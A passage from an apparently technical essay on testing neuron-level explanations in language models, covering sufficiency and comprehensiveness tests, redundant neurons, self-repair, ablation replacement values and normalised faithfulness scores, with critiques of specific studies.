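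CommonsenseQA needs a different check, because the ablated model might prefer certain candidate words whatever the question is. If the candidate comes at the end of the input, the classification layer still receives the embedding of the candidate's last token, even with all the neurons and attention layers off. So the model might prefer "waterfall" to "pebble" as the place to catch water in a cup, and also as the place to park a car. Pairing each set of candidates with an unrelated question would reveal this, because the ablated model would keep choosing the same candidates.

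### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The missing run, with every MLP neuron turned off, wouldn't show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict about the same result with no neurons as with one. Telling them apart would require further runs.

| Explanation | With neurons off at all layers and positions | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention carries the answer without the neurons | The preservation rate stays high | Answers still depend on the whole input |
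| The ablation was narrow | The preservation rate falls as the scope grows | Neurons at earlier positions matter more than those at the last |
| A few labels need little information | Many labels survive, with smaller margins | The same ablation does much more damage to next-word prediction |
| The model gives nearly everything one label | The preservation rate is close to the intact model's share of that label | Nearly all changed answers change to that label |

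The most informative test would be to widen the ablation. Yu and colleagues could turn off the neurons at the last position only, then at the last 10 positions, the last 50 and all of them. They could also vary the number of layers ablated, from one to half to all. If OPT-125m still kept 88% of its verdicts at the widest scope, the narrow-ablation explanation would be wrong. They would then need to count how often the model gave each label before and after the ablation, since a model that answered "refuted" to nearly everything could also have a high preservation rate.

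Turning off all the attention layers instead of the neurons would be a weak test of Yu and colleagues' own explanation, even though Niu and colleagues also recommend looking beyond the MLP weights to attention. The classification layer would receive information only about the last token, so the model would give nearly the same label to every MNLI pair, and about a third of its predictions would not change. This would happen even if the MLP neurons did all the computation except moving information between positions.

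A fairer comparison would leave some attention running. For example, one run could turn off attention in the last six blocks of OPT-125m, and another could turn off the MLP neurons in the same blocks. Attention in the first six blocks could then still bring information from the claim and the evidence to the last position in both runs. Yu and colleagues' explanation would gain support for the later blocks if turning off attention changed many more verdicts than turning off the neurons. Repeating the comparison with different blocks would show whether the explanation also holds earlier in the model, where the neurons' output can still affect later attention layers.

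## Redundancy: sufficient without being necessary

Neurons can pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test. This happens when attention alone determines the verdict and the model needs no neurons. It can also happen when the model does need neurons but some can replace others.

### Two small networks

Suppose a network adds the activations of two neurons, a and b, and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. On a certain input, both activations are 1. If the threshold is 0.5, either neuron alone is enough for a "yes" (an OR), but if it is 1.5, a "yes" requires both (an AND).

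| Neurons left on | Sum | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | yes | yes |
| Only a | 1 | yes | no |
| Only b | 1 | yes | no |
| Neither | 0 | no | no |

Testing a for sufficiency leaves only a on, and testing it for comprehensiveness leaves only b on. The OR network outputs "yes" in both tests, so a is sufficient but not necessary. The AND network outputs "no" in both, so a is necessary but not sufficient. The same is true of b.

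Turning off a set of neurons is the same intervention as keeping only the others. The comprehensiveness test of a set is therefore a sufficiency test of all the other neurons, read in reverse, as long as both tests cover the same layers and positions. A set is sufficient without being necessary exactly when the set and the remaining neurons can each preserve the prediction without the other. The four possible outcomes are:

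| | Prediction changes with the set off | Prediction stays with the set off |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays with only the set on | Sufficient and necessary. The set can do without the other neurons, but they can't do without the set. | Sufficient, not necessary. Either the set has a substitute among the other neurons, or the model needs no neurons at all. |
| Prediction changes with only the set on | Necessary, not sufficient. The set and the other neurons depend on each other. | Neither. The other neurons can do without the set. |

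We can distinguish the two possibilities in the top right cell by running the model with every neuron off. If the prediction changes, the redundancy is real.

The top left cell is the best result for an explanation, but the pair of a and b falls in it for both networks, so we can't tell from this result whether the neurons work together or substitute for each other. A set can also fall in this cell because it counteracts other neurons, as in the earlier example of canceling contributions. The top neurons in that example pass both tests, even though the verdict would be the same with all the neurons off.

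A neuron in the bottom right cell may still matter. Suppose a network answers "yes" if neurons a and b are both on or if a third neuron, c, is on. When all three are on, keeping only a gives "no", and turning off only a still gives "yes", so a fails both tests. But a and b together are sufficient, and b would not be sufficient without a.

Redundancy is a poor explanation for Yu and colleagues' sufficiency results. A random neuron preserved about as many predictions as the top-ranked one, so redundancy would require nearly every one of OPT-125m's 36,864 neurons to be able to support most predictions alone. It is much more likely that the predictions in that test didn't depend on any of them. Redundancy is a more plausible explanation for another of their puzzling results, that Pythia-410m kept almost all its predictions with the top 100 neurons turned off.

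### More than one minimal set

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its neurons makes it insufficient. The OR network has two minimal sets, a alone and b alone. If a prediction depends on ten separate ORs with two neurons each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets of ten neurons. Each is a correct explanation of how the model can produce the answer, even though two of them may have no neurons in common.

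*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this redundancy in circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task. It describes a circuit as a set of connections between components, which combine in three ways: AND, OR, and what it calls ADDER, where each input contributes its own share. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND. So even an ideal search for the smallest set will return different sets depending on which test the set must pass.

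A greedy search that removes one component at a time, and puts it back only if the output changes, may also return different sets from one run to the next. In the OR network, if the search removes a first, the output doesn't change. Removing b then changes the output, so the search keeps b. If it had started with b, it would have kept a.

The result also depends on which run the experiment starts from. *Noising* damages one component in a normal run, while *denoising* restores one component in a run on a corrupted input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that noising finds both parts of an AND, since damaging either one breaks the output, but neither part of an OR. Denoising finds both parts of an OR but neither part of an AND. Scoring each neuron by the effect of zeroing it alone is a form of noising, so it can miss neurons that can replace each other.

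Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising experiments. A component that appears only under noising belongs to an AND, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR, and one that appears under both is part of an ADDER. In language models, they found that ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often joined routes for different functions that the task requires.

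### Self-repair

In the OR network, both neurons are active all the time. A backup can also stay idle until the output of the component it backs up changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a component that outputs x and a later one that outputs nothing as long as x has its normal value. If x changes, the later component outputs that normal value. Suppose x is normally 2. The total is 2 + 0 in the intact model and 0 + 2 after ablating x. Ablating the first component therefore leaves the total unchanged, even though that component supplied all of it in the intact model.

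To look for such behaviour in a real model, they gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured the later layers again.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted that answer was gone. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the model, where the effects were strongest. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and had been proposed as the reason models learn backups.

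Only the first of these changes is a backup taking over. In the second, for example, a component adds 1.0 to the logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the later layer was already cancelling most of the component's contribution, not because another part replaced it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next word minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, including Pythia-410m,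 one of the three that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct word's logit.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by enough to scale everything up by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the number as a rough indication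 because the measurements are noisy.

This matters for experiments that measure logits or probabilities, but less for Yu and colleagues' tests, which compare labels. The last normalisation scales all the labels' logits by the same factor, apart from fixed biases, so it has little effect on which label has the highest logit.

MLP neurons provide some of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head on the words where it contributed most. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution. In Pythia-160m, the neurons that compensated most had typically been suppressing the correct word, and suppressed it less after the ablation. These neurons also varied between prompts, and none was among the top ten compensators for more than 16% of the words examined. The backup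 neurons found for one prompt may therefore be of little use for predicting those for another.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer adjusts the current guess at the next word to improve it. If an early head doesn't do its part, the residual stream still reflects what is missing, and a later head can supply it. In the task with Mary and John, for example, some later heads copy the correct name only after the usual heads are removed. On other text, those later heads copy names in the intact model too, so they don't serve only as backups.

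Neither study ablated single MLP neurons, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to the neuron tests. If it does apply, it should affect comprehensiveness more than sufficiency, because the sufficiency test also turns off almost all the MLP neurons that might compensate. A set that fails the comprehensiveness test may therefore still have contributed heavily to the original prediction.

### Degenerate knowledge neurons

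Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence of redundancy between MLP neurons in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They looked for groups of knowledge neurons that can replace each other, which they called "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function. Suppose a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Turning off neurons 1 and 2 has little effect, and so does turning off neurons 3, 4 and 5, but turning off all five makes the answer much less likely. The two groups are then degenerate. Deleting one group could still do harm, because it may also help to express other facts.

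Checking every combination of neurons takes too long, so the researchers searched only for pairs. They turned off each knowledge neuron alone and kept those that made little difference. Then they turned off these neurons two at a time and recorded the pairs that lowered the answer's probability by more than a threshold. They report such pairs in BERT, GPT-2 and multilingual versions of both.

This procedure can misclassify additive effects as redundancy. If the threshold for "little difference" is 5 percentage points and the threshold for a large drop is 8, two unrelated neurons that each contribute 4.5 points will count as degenerate. To rule this out for pairs, the second threshold has to be more than twice the first.

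*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to groups of any size. Chen, Cao and colleagues treated strongly connected neurons as close together, looked for clusters that persisted over a wide range of distances, and kept those that gave the answer a high enough probability when active. Their definition also requires the answer to be much less likely with all the groups off than with any one of them on, a condition missing from Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test.

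They then turned off every possible selection of a fact's groups. The table shows how far the answer's probability fell in GPT-2, relative to its original value. It includes three standard clustering methods and the earlier search for pairs. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the average drop expected with some groups off if each group contributed its own share. That is half the drop with all groups off, because each selection can be paired with the one that contains the remaining groups.

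| How the neurons were grouped | Some groups off | All groups off | Some off, if effects simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strength (2024) | 9.3% | 55.6% | 27.8% |
| K-means | 34.4% | 38.9% | 19.4% |
| DBSCAN | 23.9% | 34.7% | 17.4% |
| Hierarchical clustering | 20.8% | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| Pairs (2023) | −0.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The groups in the first row behave like an OR, since with some of them off, the answer loses only a third of what addition predicts. The standard clusters lose more than addition predicts, so they behave more like an AND. The last row is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study's claim that GPT-2 needs at least one neuron of each pair, because turning off both neurons had little effect on GPT-2 in this comparison.

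Even in the first row, the answer keeps 44% of its probability with every group turned off, so other parts of the model also support it. Chen and colleagues selected the groups partly because they could express the fact. The result is good evidence that redundant groups exist in GPT-2, but it doesn't show how many facts have them.

All these groups respond to the same prompt. The same team's work on query localization, which compared different wordings, also shows that removing a fact completely can damage the model. For the facts in LLaMA3-8b whose neurons varied most between wordings, Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for all the wordings together. The success score on other wordings rose tenfold, to 0.40, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text roughly doubled, so some of the success may have come from general damage.

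### Searching for sufficient conditions

One alternative to relying on high attribution scores is to search for sufficient neurons directly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, do this for the next token a model produces. (This is Haonan Yu, the third Yu with a method for ranking or testing neurons.) Their search has four steps:

1. Make many altered versions of the prompt by deleting or replacing tokens.
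2. Run Circuit Tracer, an attribution tool from Anthropic, on each version. Record every neuron's activation and its contribution to the output.
3. Go through the neurons from the highest average contribution down. Fix each one at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, and keep it in the set only if this makes the original output survive on more of the altered prompts. Stop when the output survives on 90% of them.
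4. Try removing each neuron from the set, and leave it out if the rate stays at 90% or more.

Circuit Tracer replaces parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, so what WASD calls neurons may not be MLP neurons in the usual sense.

They tested WASD on Gemma-2-2B with 1,820 sentences from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and 2,191 factual prompts from CounterFact. For comparison, they fixed the neurons with the highest Circuit Tracer scores at whichever multiple of their activations worked best. The table shows how often the output stayed the same when they altered the prompt.

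| Neurons fixed | SST-2 | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| WASD (average of 1.53 and 2.82 neurons) | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Top 3 by score | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Top 5 by score | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| Top 10 by score | 31.0% | 50.3% |

WASD's search targets a 90% rate, so rates close to that are expected. The small number of neurons needed is more informative, as is the finding that fixing more high-scoring neurons made the result worse on SST-2. Neurons with high individual scores can therefore be a bad set for controlling the output. But the paper doesn't report how often the output stays the same when no neurons are fixed, so we can't tell how much of the 92% is due to the chosen neurons, or whether fixing the high-scoring ones helped at all.

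WASD also tests a different kind of sufficiency from Yu and colleagues, who tested a single remaining neuron. It leaves the rest of the model on and forces a few neurons far above their normal activations. This shows that the neurons can produce an output, but not that they produced it in the original run. In one experiment, the search found neurons that keep the output in Chinese when the prompt is in Chinese. Fixing their activations made Gemma-2-2B complete English prompts in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the top five neurons by Circuit Tracer score. The model would normally have continued in English, so this result doesn't explain its original output.

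The search stops at the first set that works, which can depend on the order in which it tries the neurons. Yu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best set. They also don't turn the chosen neurons off to see whether the model needs them. If the output on the original prompt stayed the same with those neurons off, they would be sufficient when forced but not necessary, and a search that excluded them might find a second set that works just as well.

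## Replacement values and baselines

Yu and colleagues set ablated neurons to zero, but other replacement values are possible, and the choice can affect whether the model's prediction stays the same. The meaning of a score also depends on the baseline researchers compare it with.

### Zeroing a neuron that is always on

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 and stays between 2.9 and 3.1 on every input. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a classifier's margin, the logit of "supported" minus the logit of "refuted". The neuron therefore always adds between 1.45 and 1.55 to the margin, much like a bias. Setting its activation to zero lowers the margin by about 1.5 on every claim, which changes the verdict wherever the margin was between 0 and about 1.5. Setting it to 3 moves the margin by at most 0.05. Both replacements remove all the information the activation carries about the claim, so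 the extra verdict changes under zero are not caused by losing that information.

The most active neurons that Dai and colleagues measured in BERT averaged 2.472 on prompts that express a fact and nearly as much on random prompts. Only 0.228 of that activation is specific to the fact, so zeroing the neurons removes far more than the fact-specific part.

Using zero as the baseline may have affected the comprehensiveness results. Yu and colleagues start integrated gradients from zero, so a neuron whose activation is always near 3 can get a high score on many claims. Zeroing the top 100 neurons changed 161 of OPT-125m's verdicts on AVeriTeC, and some of these changes may come from removing a constant contribution. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because few of them are likely to have such a large constant effect. If the verdicts still changed when the same 100 neurons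 were set to their average activations, that would be better evidence that the neurons carry information about particular claims.

The effect grows when a test zeroes thousands of neurons at once. An MLP layer adds its average output to the residual stream when every neuron is at its average activation, but only its bias when every neuron is at zero. The difference is a vector that is the same for every input, and the later layers learned to work on a stream that normally contains it. Without it, layer normalisation divides by a different number and the next layer's keys match different patterns. If the sufficiency test covered all 12 blocks of OPT-125m, the last block received a stream that lacked the fixed vectors of the 11 blocks before it. It never received such a stream in training, so there is no reason to expect its output to be sensible.

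Zero is therefore a harsh replacement, which affects the two tests in opposite ways. If the prediction stays the same when neurons are set to zero, that is stronger evidence that the model didn't need them, but if the prediction changes, that is weaker evidence that the model needed them.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input.

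Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, one for each label, that relies entirely on one component. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second, although the component is equally useless in both.

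Spoofing may explain why GPT-2 small did worse than chance at choosing between two names with 30% of its neurons removed. If it had only lost the relevant information, it should have been right about half the time.

Li and Janson point out that hardly any replacement value keeps the model in its usual states. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing one neuron alone creates a combination that practically never occurs. The important issue is how later layers respond to that combination. Dropout would train later layers to treat a zero as missing information, but Li and Janson expect that it would also spread the model's computation over more components, making the model harder to explain.

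### Values from other inputs

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. It avoids the large constant shift, but an average can also distort what later layers compute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. A later neuron that responds to anything above 0.5 would then respond to every input instead of one in ten. The mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson warn that it can be arbitrarily bad in a real model.

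The average also depends on whether researchers compute it separately for each token position. If they do, and only one prompt in the dataset has a 30th token, the average at that position is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation changes nothing there. Li and Janson pool the later positions to avoid this.

Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the same neuron's activation on another input, chosen at random. This value is one the neuron takes on real text, but it can still carry false information about the current text, as the example with two inputs shows. The result also depends on which input supplies the value, so the test needs several draws.

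*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, instead pairs each input with a fixed counterpart. For a prompt about Mary and John, the counterpart might be the same sentence with other names. Most tokens are the same, so most of the replacement values from the counterpart fit the rest of the computation. This works well for sentences built from templates, but it is hard to say what the counterpart of a fact-checked claim with several pages of evidence would be.

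An attribution score has a reference point too, and it makes sense to use the same one for the ranking and for the test. When Arora and colleagues have paired prompts, they compute integrated gradients from the neuron's activation on the second prompt, w′, instead of from zero:

score = (w̄ − w′) × average gradient between w′ and w̄

For the neuron that is always near 3, the first factor might be 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2 instead of 3.1. With a similar average gradient, its score would be about a fifteenth as large, and it would drop far down the ranking.

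### What a replacement leaves in place

Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt calls for a name, for example, the average activations still reflect that the next word should be a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of replacement partly determines which task the circuit is tested on. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can both identify that a name comes next and choose the right one, while mean ablation tests only whether it can choose the right name.

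Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known because its weights come from a program rather than from training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection doesn't seem to matter, whereas zeroing removes the information and ruins the output. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and found that three search algorithms, all using resampling or an approximation of it, failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the connections that matter under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

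On AVeriTeC, the choice of dataset for the averages would also matter. About 61% of the claims have the verdict "refuted", so activations averaged over all the claims may push the model towards "refuted". A model with every neuron set to its average could keep many of its verdicts for that reason alone. Averaging over an equal number of claims with each verdict would reduce the problem.

### The optimal constant

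Li and Janson propose to replace a component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with the component at a, intact model)

Here L measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Because a* has no formula, it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement uses different constants on different runs, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from other input-independent replacements to spoofing.

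They compared the replacement values on the task with two names by ablating the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. They measured damage as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with paired inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
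| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing does nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. Zeroing also ranks the components differently, and its ranking agrees least with the one from paired inputs, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the older methods. The optimal constant and paired inputs do nearly the same damage for the median component, but their average damage differs by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of that difference.

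The extra damage may not all be spoofing. The optimal constant is fitted to prompts that all call for a name, so, like the mean, it can preserve whatever the component normally contributes to producing one. If producing a name counts as part of the component's function, some of the damage from zeroing comes from losing that contribution. The experiment also covers heads and whole layers rather than single neurons, which can only add more or less of one fixed vector.

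The choice of replacement can also change how good a whole circuit looks. The same task has a well-known circuit found by hand. Under mean, resampled or paired replacements, Li and Janson found smaller circuits with about 85% less damage than that one, which makes the original look poor. Under optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage.

The original study reported a score of 87% for this circuit, but Miller and colleagues found that the score could fall below 0% or rise above 100%, depending on the replacement, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them. The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose that in the full model the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and that the circuit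 alone gives 2 on both. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit recovers 80%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

### The empty model as the zero point

The percentage in that example compares the circuit with the full model, so 0% means that the model has no preference between the names. A classifier without any MLP neurons may still have a strong preference for the right label, and a selected set of neurons shouldn't get credit for it. Arora and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues therefore subtract the result of the empty model, in which every component under study is ablated. Let m be a measure of the model's output, such as a difference between two logits, averaged over the dataset. For a circuit C,

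circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Arora and colleagues pair this with a second score that replaces C with everything except C:

circuit completeness = (m(full without C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency, and completeness to comprehensiveness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does as well alone as the full model. Its completeness is 0, which is the good end of the scale despite the name, because the model without the circuit does no better than the empty model.

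In an earlier example, attention contributed 2.0 to a classifier's margin and three neurons contributed 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, so m(full) is 2.6 and m(empty) is 2.0. Keeping only the first neuron gives a margin of 2.5 and a faithfulness of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Keeping only the third gives a margin of 1.8 and a faithfulness of −0.33. The normalised scores differ even though both neurons preserve the label.

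When contributions add, as here, faithfulness and completeness sum to 1. Any other sum shows that the neurons interact. In the OR network, where either of two neurons is enough for a "yes", each neuron has a faithfulness and a completeness of 1. In the AND network, where a "yes" needs both neurons, the two measures are 0 for each neuron.

The scores can also fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. In the version of that example with cancelling contributions (3.0 from the top neurons and −2.4 from the others), the denominator is still 0.6, so the top neurons have a faithfulness of 5 and a completeness of −4. Such extreme scores are a sign that large contributions are cancelling, or that the full and empty models hardly differ, leaving little for a set of neurons to explain.

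The replacement value still affects faithfulness after normalising. Suppose the full model has a margin of 3 and the circuit alone has a margin of 2, whether the other neurons are set to zero or to their means. If the empty model has a margin of −1 under zeroing and 1 under mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Zeroing gives the higher score only because it lowers the empty model's margin more.

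### The 2024 results on the normalised scale

Yu and colleagues didn't run the empty model, but their random neuron can stand in for it, since one neuron out of tens of thousands probably makes little difference. The measure m is then the preservation rate, and m(full) is 100, because the intact model always agrees with itself. For OPT-125m on AVeriTeC, the top neuron's faithfulness is

(88.00 − 87.00) / (100 − 87.00) = 0.08

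The table applies the same arithmetic to the other published rates. None of these scores appear in the paper.

| Model | Dataset | Faithfulness of the top neuron | Completeness of the top 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | AVeriTeC | 0.08 | −1.48 |
| OPT-125m | MNLI | 0.003 | 0.55 |
| OPT-125m | CommonsenseQA | −0.002 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410m | AVeriTeC | −0.009 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410m | MNLI | −0.001 | 0.99 |
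| Pythia-410m | CommonsenseQA | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| BLOOM-560m | AVeriTeC | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| BLOOM-560m | MNLI | 0.006 | 0.70 |
| BLOOM-560m | CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0.99 |

Preservation rates between 65% and 89% give faithfulness scores close to zero. The stand-in for the empty model isn't exact, but a different baseline wouldn't make the top neuron look much better than a random one. If the true empty model kept only 80% of OPT-125m's verdicts on AVeriTeC, the top neuron would score 0.40 and a random neuron 0.35.

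Random sets of 100 neurons have completeness scores between 0.96 and 1.00 throughout, so the lower scores on AVeriTeC and MNLI do distinguish the ranking from chance. The score of −1.48 for OPT-125m again suggests cancellation. BLOOM-560m's score of −0.03 on AVeriTeC is close to the ideal of 0, but a model would also score near 0 if it answered "refuted" to nearly every claim after either ablation.

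### How often a test prefers a real explanation

A test of faithfulness should itself be able to tell good explanations from bad ones. Chan and colleagues call this ability diagnosticity. For two explanations u and v of the same prediction,

diagnosticity = P(the test favours u, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can check the condition directly, so Chan and colleagues assume that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. They prove that this causes little error as long as the assumption is nearly always right. For instance, if the real explanation is more faithful with a probability above 95%, the resulting diagnosticity is within five percentage points of the true value.

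The probability-based versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best in the comparison. The two measures based on changed labels did worst. The first is whether removing the top word changes the label, and the second is how many words must be removed before it changes. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked first of four by the number of words removed and last by sufficiency.

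The tests of Yu and colleagues also count labels, and a yes-or-no result often produces a tie. If a tie counts as half a preference, diagnosticity follows from the published rates:

diagnosticity = 0.5 + (pass rate of top neurons − pass rate of random neurons) / 2

For OPT-125m on AVeriTeC, this gives 0.5 + 0.01/2 = 50.5% for sufficiency, barely better than a coin toss, and 66% for comprehensiveness, where a changed verdict is a pass. On MNLI, it gives 50.0% for sufficiency and 52.4% for comprehensiveness.

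A result near 50% may mean that the test isn't sensitive enough, or that the top neuron is no better an explanation than a random one. Running the test on models whose workings are known can help show which is true. One such model is the tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of "x" characters, and Mueller and colleagues trained another that uses a known circuit for the task with two names. If a test couldn't distinguish the correct components of such a model from random ones, the test would be at fault.

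### Curves over the number of neurons

Yu and colleagues test sufficiency only with sets of 1 neuron and comprehensiveness only with sets of 100. Mueller and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods shouldn't depend on a single set size. They measure a circuit's faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot the scores as a curve. In OPT-125m, the same percentages would give sets of about 37, 74, 184, 369, 737, 1,843, 3,686, 7,373, 18,432 and 36,864 neurons.

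They summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Suppose two methods both score 0 with no components and 1 with all of them, but with half the components the first scores 1.2 and the second 1.0. With straight lines between the points, the first method has a CPR of 0.85 and the second 0.75. The distances from 1 at the three sizes are 1, 0.2 and 0 for the first method and 1, 0 and 0 for the second. Joining these with straight lines too gives CMDs of 0.35 and 0.25. The first method is better at finding components that help with the task, and presumably leaves out some that hurt, but the second is better at reproducing what the model does, which is what an explanation of the model's predictions should do.

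Both areas give little weight to small sets, because sizes up to 1% of the model cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, while sizes from 50% to 100% cover half of it. Someone who wants to explain a prediction by a few dozen neurons would learn more from the curve itself, plotted with set size on a logarithmic scale.

Published results for OPT-125m on AVeriTeC imply an unusual comprehensiveness curve, which falls and then rises again as more neurons are turned off. The model keeps 100% of its verdicts with no neurons off, 67.8% with the top 100 off, and presumably about 87% with all of them off. The result of a test with a single size therefore depends heavily on where in the dip that size lies.

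A second curve for random sets of neurons would show where the ranking makes a difference. The two curves meet at both ends, because there is only one way to choose no neurons and one way to choose all of them. A sufficiency test with one neuron out of 36,864 is very close to the no-neuron end, where even a perfect ranking may do little better than chance.

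## Small sets of neurons that pass both tests

Yu and colleagues tested sufficiency with only one neuron, and the top-ranked neuron did no better than a random one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested larger sets, mostly of 3 to about 200 neurons. Many of these sets preserve a prediction when they are the only neurons left on, and turning them off largely destroys it.

### Singular and plural verbs

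Arora and colleagues tested sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. The model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Each sentence has a counterpart with the other number, such as "The secretary near the cars", for which "has" is right. The simplest of the four sentence patterns has only a noun ("The parents"), and the others add a phrase or a clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

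For each pattern, they scored the neurons on 300 sentence pairs, kept those with the highest average scores, and tested them on 40 other pairs. In the tests, they replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its average. They then measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, normalised so that the model scores 1 when intact and 0 when every neuron is replaced.

With RelP ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Keeping only these neurons preserved almost all of the difference that all the neurons together make, and replacing only them removed almost all of it. Integrated gradients also found good sets, but they had to be larger.

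Each of the 200 is a neuron at a particular token position, so the same neuron can be counted more than once. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a five-word opening has about 2.3 million combinations of neuron and position. The 200 are less than 0.01% of these.

This set is chosen on some sentences and tested on others, whereas Yu and colleagues chose a new set for each instance and tested it on that same instance. This set's success therefore can't come from quirks of the test sentences. But the 40 test pairs follow the same pattern as the 300, so the results don't show that the same neurons handle agreement in ordinary text.

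Most predictions don't come with a matched counterpart, so Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons using only the original sentences. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The same was true when they set the other neurons to zero instead of their averages. Setting neurons to zero, as Yu and colleagues did, therefore doesn't by itself prevent a small set from doing well.

A small set of neurons can still have a complicated structure. Arora and colleagues also looked for the important connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that even their small circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

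### What attention still does

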